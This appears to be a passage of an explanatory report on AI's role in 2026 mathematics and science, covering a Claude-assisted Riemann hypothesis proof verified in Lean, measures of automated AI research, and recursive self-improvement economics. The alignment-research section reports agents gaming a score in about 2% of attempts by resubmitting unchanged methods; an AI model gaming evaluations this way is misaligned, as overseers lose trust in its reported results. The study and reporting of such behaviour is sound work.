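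It is unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model has started to do some of what Wolf said it couldn't. But their suspicion is weak evidence, because research papers contain many specific open questions that a model could collect. Going against expert opinion is also less remarkable if agents try to both prove and disprove every statement, as they did with Navier–Stokes.

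Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Specialists could then see whether it fails mostly on problems that seem to need a new idea, or about equally often on all kinds. That would be better evidence about its insight than another 700 proofs.

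## One mathematician, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's bulk release, Levent Alpöge of rival company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous conjecture than any proved in that release. Alpöge, who had worked on the Euler equations with Buckmaster, was the only mathematician working with Claude on the proof, and he gave it much of the credit. He had prepared for this problem since his student days and steered Claude toward a method he knew, so the case offers some evidence about how much a machine adds to an expert.

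### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. As Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) explains, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion and misses by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the miss can ever be. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

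ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero control the errors in the estimate. Apart from some harmless zeros at the negative even numbers, Riemann conjectured that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, then for any x above 2,657 the estimate misses by less than

√x · ln x / (8π),

which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would make the error grow almost as fast as x^0.9 in places.

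Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of results that assume it. Alpöge also claimed to have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to related functions and so covers, for example, the primes that end in 3.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the code runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take about 48 years. Several news outlets reported that Claude had also written out the argument in 250,000 pages, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this figure was a joke, for which Alpöge apologized.

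Nobody has to read the code to check it. But as with the Navier–Stokes proof, people had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the right one, that the code didn't assume something it should have proved, and that no bug in Lean had let a false proof through.

People had written a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement, so neither he nor Claude had altered the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

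To guard against bugs, the checkers ran several separately written programs on an exported copy of the proof. One, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes, and another, nanoda, took about 28. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect argument.

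On November 21, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the argument. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Sutherland's checks also covered related statements about the generalized one. Some of the full rechecks were still running on November 22, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, but by then several programs with little in common would have had to miss the same error.

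The $1 million prize will take much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize.

Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, and he worked with an internal version of Claude. It is therefore impossible to say whether one expert with Claude was a cheaper way to solve a Millennium problem than OpenAI's 10,000 agents.

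### Who did what in the six weeks

Choosing the problem took no originality, since the Riemann hypothesis had been on mathematicians' lists of great open problems for more than a century. Alpöge also had a personal reason to choose it. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that solving it was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

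According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That statement concerns the number of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 when only the remainders after division by a prime matter. For the prime 101, one would expect about 101 solutions, and the theorem guarantees that the true number differs from 101 by at most 2√101, or about 20. The Riemann hypothesis likewise says that the error in estimating the number of primes up to N is roughly the size of √N.

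Stepanov's trick was to build a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution he wanted to count. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for example, has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2, meaning that the zero counts three times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there are at most 100 solutions. To prove that a zero has multiplicity 10, one shows that the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero at that point.

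This argument fails for ordinary whole numbers because there is no derivative to take. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. To bound a sum over primes up to a given number, the proof needs a chain about as long as that number's square root, so a sum up to a trillion would need roughly a million lifts. Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

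Accounts of his note disagree about who thought of its central idea, the chain. According to Freedom Bunker, Alpöge steered the work toward the right setting and Claude supplied the chain, while Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Even if the idea was Alpöge's and Claude made it work, perhaps nobody would have thought to try a chain of such extraordinary length.

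The dates don't establish how much of the work was Claude's. A timeline that Claude compiled begins on October 6 with the "Stepanov determinant". By October 20, Alpöge and Claude were trying other approaches based on the distribution of primes. On November 15 they combined several methods, and the only entry for the next day is "GRH", for the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that its share grew toward the end.

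He may be unable to say much more. In a footnote he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them relies on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". So a good deal of the evidence about Claude's contribution comes from Claude, and Alpöge, who reports it, works for the company that sells Claude. The company's shares began trading the day before he published, though he says that a cynical reading of the timing is false. He had also wanted to solve this problem for most of his life, which gave him a strong reason to claim more of the credit than he did.

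### A machine's insight or an expert's judgment

An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of what Claude could do without him. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. Anthropic says Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the result only afterwards.

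Even raising the share to 100% wouldn't have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros. Suppose 1,000 of the first million zeros were off the line, and a million of the first trillion. The share on the line would rise from 99.9% to 99.9999%. If the pattern continued, the share would keep approaching 100% while the number of exceptions grew forever. James Maynard, the Oxford mathematician, said in August that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis.

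Claude produced a partial result when given encouragement, and about three months later it produced a proof with Alpöge. That suggests Alpöge's choice of method mattered a great deal. But the November version of Claude may have been better or had more computing time, and other people's work had also advanced. On October 6, the day Alpöge's timeline begins, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. The matching dates don't show that Alpöge used OpenAI's result, but it might have encouraged him, much as the rumor about Buckmaster encouraged OpenAI.

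Alpöge has used Claude to produce several major results in five months. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July he used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Quanta Magazine describes another proof of his, which he announced in a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude. One expert complained that it was too badly written to check quickly, so another mathematician wrote a clearer version. This many results are hard to put down to luck. But as an Anthropic employee he could use versions of Claude that most mathematicians couldn't, so his record doesn't show how much of his success came from his judgment and how much from his tools.

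"Amplified expertise" seems an incomplete description of the Riemann proof, because Claude produced an argument that Alpöge has to learn. If Claude had only made him faster, he would have been able to follow the argument already. But no public evidence shows that Claude would have started from Stepanov's method on its own. Most likely, Alpöge narrowed the search to a promising area and Claude found something there that he would not have found, at least not soon.

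A repeat by someone else would be much better evidence than Alpöge's recollections, and software makes one possible. If Anthropic has kept the model he used, it could run it again with other people in charge and without access to anything published after October 6. If a programmer who knew no number theory got a proof, the proof didn't require expert judgment. If other number theorists succeeded with different methods, it required an expert, but not Alpöge in particular. If only people who began with Stepanov succeeded, the decisive choice was probably Alpöge's. Each arrangement would need several runs, since any single attempt might fail by chance. Outsiders can't do this now because they have neither the model nor the prompts.

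### Two other announcements on the same day

Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without any help from AI. Understanding AI reports that Masullo had shown his work to other mathematicians months earlier but hadn't finished writing it up. If his proof had held, this would have been one of the most striking cases on record of two people independently making the same discovery, one with AI and one without. That both announcements came on the same date would have meant little, though, because Masullo's supporters had an obvious reason to hurry once they heard about Alpöge's release.

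*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people, working with coding agents, translated Masullo's 940-page draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Human proofs often survive errors of that kind. The more serious finding is that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Unless Masullo can prove that step independently, he has restated the problem instead of solving it. The hypothesis therefore had one proof as of November 30.

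McBurnett rightly admires how quickly the volunteers checked the draft, since referees can take years over a manuscript that long. Masullo benefited less than Alpöge did. Both arguments were far too long for most mathematicians to read, but Alpöge's was in a form that computers could check overnight.

Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a further result on Navier–Stokes that day. According to *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026), they claim to have shown, with help from AI, that a fluid can blow up even when no outside force acts on it. OpenAI's September proof left that question open, and it is closer to what most people working on the equations wanted to know. Buckmaster released an unpolished draft, and the pair had yet to publish the numerical certificate meant to confirm the result, so for now it deserves less confidence than the Riemann proof.

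### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said after the certification that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about how much that matters.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Their reason is that a proof lets a mathematician, in principle, go through the argument herself instead of taking anyone's word for the theorem. They admit that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians usually regard a formal proof as the ideal. They think the flood of machine-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

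Anyone who accepts Alpöge's theorem today is trusting software, but they can also download the code and run a checker or even write a new one, which is more than most mathematicians do for the theorems they cite from other fields. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also relied on a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map. People argued for years about whether that counted as a proof, but almost nobody now doubts the theorem. Similarly, the hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption, whatever one calls Alpöge's code.

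De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what is missing. A mathematician who learns only that a statement is true can use it, but can't apply the reason it's true to the next problem. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, similarly wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly, not by whether it meets a production quota of theorems.

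In an interview a month before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao said that mathematics was leaving its "heroic age" of people like Andrew Wiles, who worked alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and entering an "industrial era" of large-scale work. He thought that this would make exciting things possible but that some things would be lost. He was harsher after the Riemann proof. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it and comparing it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the landscape barren.

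That may be true of the first few days, but it is hard to reconcile with what Tao said in March, that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the 17 million lines contain new mathematics that people have yet to extract. Otherwise, the problem was less valuable than he thought, and mathematics lost less when it was solved.

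Attempts to extract it began at once. Alpöge had predicted that others would shorten the proof drastically, and within ten days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut it to about 300,000 lines. A reader who would have needed 48 years for the original would need about ten months for this version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI models in writing a 265-page exposition, and followed it with a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, drafted by Claude, which lists the steps still taken on trust.

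Within ten days, a company called Axiom also extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean. The method has therefore already led to some further results. It is less clear that people are learning from it, since machines wrote most of the explanations. Maynard told reporters that he was "super excited" but found the result "slightly unsatisfying" because it came from AI. He also noted that no human fully understood the proof yet.

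Tao had already proposed a remedy in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer. He argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls proof digestion, meaning exposition, refereeing and publication. The last stage is to replace the first proof of a theorem with the right one, which he considers the most valuable part of the process. He warned that journals and prizes were designed for a time when proofs were scarce. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT go further and expect the fight over priority to fade, just as nobody would fight over gold if a philosopher's stone could make any amount of it. (Etingof has worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic since July, though he says his views are older than that.)

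The Navier–Stokes quarrel suggests that AI companies haven't adopted this change in attitude. Digesting proofs may not remain a human job either. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it spends too long on trivial points and too little time on interesting ones, but developers can work on that weakness.

This is also the first AI result with a serious chance of meeting Wolf's standard, a link between distant areas that opens a new field. Hector Pasten, the mathematician who had praised some of OpenAI's citations, told Scientific American that a correct and well-understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone" (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). Whether the chain of theta lifts does this depends on what people do with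 it. Wolf could still say that Riemann asked the question and Alpöge decided where to look for the answer.

### The forecasts it overturned

Almost everyone who made a prediction expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved for longer. Some forecasters had said 2035. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave the Forecasting Research Institute a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and two were solved by late November. Together, these forecasts suggest that people were underestimating how fast AI was improving at mathematics, although the 10% forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

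Two of the more skeptical statements were more accurate than they first appear. Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Maynard said he saw no pathway. Both were discussing the methods behind the 67.2% result, whereas the proof started from Stepanov's method.

Alpöge had assumed that he had decades. In October 2026, Tao guessed that people and machines might solve the problem together by 2050, using a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics. They did solve it together, about 24 years before 2050.

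## AI agents in AI research and the natural sciences

Riemann posed his question in 1859, and once a proof existed, computers could check it within days. Most scientists, by contrast, have to decide what to ask, and they persuade one another with experiments that can be badly designed or misread. AI research falls in between. Researchers can measure whether a change to a model raises its score on a test, but they have no test for which changes are worth trying or whether the score matters.

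### What AI laboratories pay for

AI companies are especially keen to automate their own research, because an AI that did it well could help build a better one. Yet in the summer of 2025 they were also offering individual researchers huge sums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that he was exaggerating how common such offers were. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

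These offers fit the skeptic's claim that a few people account for most of what matters, but they are weaker evidence than they look. If a company spends $50 billion on computers, a researcher who gets 0.5% more out of them is worth $250 million to it, so a small difference in ability can justify a huge offer when the budget is large enough. The company may also be paying for what the researcher knows about a rival's unpublished methods.

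*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a leading model, and that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. The laboratories were spending mainly on experiments, as Edison did, and paying high salaries to people who could choose which ones to run.

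By 2026 AI companies were also buying a lot of machine labor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million a year, compared with about $62 million a year for Deitke's reported offer. But that offer came before the agents of 2026, so it doesn't show whether companies still value people as highly.

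### How the laboratories measure automation

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
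|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90% at this level or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

*The upper levels of Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's figures for August 2026, as Mint reports them.*

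Only AL5 requires the AI to find the problem, and Claude didn't reach it in any of the work Anthropic measured. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt, but a high-level prompt can leave many decisions to the AI. An agent told to make a model better at chemistry has more to decide than one told to fix a particular bug, though both could count as AL4.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks extracted from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Claude was therefore assessing its own work for the company that sells it. Generous grading would raise the figure in every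 month, so the increase is more believable than the 26% itself. The share was below 1% in February, or 1% in March according to the Reuters report in The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Even the increase may exaggerate the change, because AL4 is a threshold. If Claude went from doing slightly less than most of a typical task to slightly more, many tasks could reach AL4 at once.

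OpenAI had announced its own milestone on September 6. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

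Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labor. OpenAI sorted their activity into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Between January and August, use grew across the stages of research, but agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. This could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves, and the usage data can't distinguish the two.

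Cunningham and colleagues report a more direct comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which human researchers and Claude each made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and in April 2026 the newer Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Such decisions are close to what researchers call taste, and the later result favors Claude. But a win rate gives every decision the same weight. In real research, one decision about what to work on can matter more than a hundred about how to do it, so a model could make most of the small decisions better than people and still produce a bad project.

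### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole projects based on the central questions of two papers. Researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it was built for. These researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, extra computers for experiments and access to the open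 web.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses seemed not to work. On the tables question, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, using small tests and artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished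 with more than half of their credit unspent.

At Bell Labs, the transistor came out of an effort to understand why Shockley's design had failed. When a test failed, these agents concluded that the idea was wrong without checking whether the test was sound. That is a weakness in research judgment, but it comes after the choice of problem, which people had already made for the agents.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI can recognize bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could train models to satisfy the reviewer, which would give a lot of research something like a score. But both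 papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognizes quality or rejects everything. Amodei's 5% chance of failure depends partly on which is true.

These two projects are limited evidence. The graders knew they were reading a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. No human outsider attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. The agents also couldn't give up without writing a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Still, a second run of the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, and its agent used up its credit in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest available model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately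 limited it in frontier AI research. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra.

### Ten problems with a score

The same model did far better when it had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. All ten already had public tests. For each behavior, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train a small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. All five could read the code and a leaderboard of the scores.

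The agents' methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of about six hours of work.

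The contest was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If human and machine ideas were equally good, the best of about 150 machine methods and four human ones for each behavior would come from a machine about 97% of the time, and machines would win all seven contests more than 80% of the time. The agents' seven wins therefore show that they can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to the researchers, but not that a typical machine idea is better than a typical human one.

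In a more convincing comparison from the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so research taste, at least in the form of a starting suggestion, added nothing measurable. This makes sense when each attempt takes half an hour and earns a score, because an agent can abandon a poor starting point after a few tries, which a biologist whose experiment takes two years can't do.

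The agents also proposed similar methods. To reduce excessive agreement with users, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own better answers. To reduce power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. Both approaches dominate the published literature. When Chen and colleagues added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the novelty ratings of the winning methods rose from about 40 to about 65 out of 100, above the human ideas. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on excessive agreement. The similarity between copies therefore seems to depend partly on what their owner asks for, although more variety didn't reliably improve results.

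Chen's agents succeeded where Kirgis's failed, although both used the same model. The setups differed in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that Chen's agents never had to judge whether their research was any good. People had decided which behaviors mattered, chosen the tests and combined the results into a single score. Even then, the agents cheated in about 2% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

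### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 help train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 devised training data that brought the early version to 65% on a test of the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some training of this kind. If AI can improve its successors, and they can improve theirs, the process might speed up without more people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and try to work out whether it has begun.

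Their model extends the ideas production function by letting the AI itself contribute to research. They measure its ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The condition for acceleration is

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, e is how much research effort increases with each point on the index, and c is how much the index rises as algorithms improve. Recently, the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year, while research inputs have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Past models suggest c is about 6.5. For r × e × c to exceed 1, e must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

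Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, those points nearly double the research effort, which is about enough to keep progress from slowing as improvements get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that a 2026 Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required more than a ninefold gain.

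This is somewhat reassuring, but the margin is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three. If so, and if research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. The calculation suggests that the threshold has probably not been reached yet. Cunningham and colleagues claim little more than that, since they think the effect of each extra point is growing.

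They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at whatever it can check easily, such as code, mathematics and its own training, but remain less good at finding major breakthroughs or developing what they call "vision" or "taste". The loop would still run, because improvements to an algorithm are easy to check. A company could then have an AI that improves very quickly and still depend on people to tell it what to work on.

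### An enzyme and a theory of gravity

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, its researchers chose the question long before Claude worked on it, and Claude started with at least part of the answer, which would count as contamination in a rediscovery test.

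Claude may still have contributed something important. Hilbert did valuable work on general relativity after Einstein had explained the problem to him. But laboratory tests that confirm the enzyme discovery can't show how much of it was Claude's. That would require comparing what the Copenhagen group had told Claude with what Claude added. OpenAI's dispute with Buckmaster over Navier–Stokes raised the same difficulty, and there too the company held most of the relevant records.

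No one else has claimed the quantum theory of gravity that Chandrasekaran developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have been looking for such a theory since the 1930s, so choosing the problem took ambition but no originality. Any originality would have to be in the approach he and the model worked out together.

The theory is also harder to judge than a proof. Other physicists can check whether its calculations give finite answers, and Oppenheim's objections are of this kind. But a consistent theory may still be wrong about nature. Even with a thousand AI collaborators, a theorist would have to wait for an experiment to test it, because the effects that would distinguish one quantum theory of gravity from another are generally far too small for existing instruments to detect.

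Castellacci and colleagues cite a study which found that leading models from four companies tend to make the same errors in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. If two models each got 10% of questions wrong and their errors were independent, the second would repeat only 10% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.8, it would repeat 82% of them. A panel of AI referees checking for mistakes would then be much less useful than its size suggests. Lean doesn't have this problem, because its checks aren't subject to the same errors as the model that wrote the proof.

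### Three times as many papers

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary work than the disputed discoveries that attract attention. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural science papers for work that used AI methods. They found that scientists who published such work produced about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Most of the AI in these papers is machine learning for analyzing data, not agents that run their own projects.

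According to Castellacci and colleagues, scientists using AI received 4.84 times as many citations, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

Selection could account for much of the tripling. Scientists with large, well-funded laboratories are more likely to adopt new methods, and they would publish more in any case. If they would have published twice as much as other scientists without AI, then AI multiplied their output by only 1.5. If one AI paper is enough to make someone an AI user, the comparison is also biased by how much each scientist publishes. Suppose that every paper has a 5% chance of using AI and that AI has no effect on productivity. A scientist with three papers then has a 14% chance of counting as a user, and one with thirty has a 79% chance. Users would look far more productive because scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. Merton's count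 of Kelvin's multiple discoveries had a similar weakness.

Castellacci and colleagues also cite a study of 2.1 million preprints, which found that researchers using language models posted between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Language models are a different technology, so both results can be right, but this one suggests that most scientists should not expect a tripling.

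Selection may also explain some of the narrowing. AI methods need data, and scientists in fields with a lot of data adopt them first. Papers that use AI would therefore cover fewer topics even if no scientist had changed direction because of it. But if scientists are moving towards questions that suit AI, it is already influencing which problems get studied, even though scientists still choose them. Separating these explanations would require following similar scientists before and after some of them gained access to AI for reasons unrelated to their plans.

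Individual papers can still be original when research covers a narrower range of topics. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, examined more than a million publications and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on this measure. They may have been cited more because AI is fashionable, and the comparison can't show that AI caused the difference. The kind of novelty also depended on how scientists used AI. Those who applied an existing tool mostly combined earlier work in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to a problem in their own field were more likely to introduce new terms, the closest thing in these data to new concepts.
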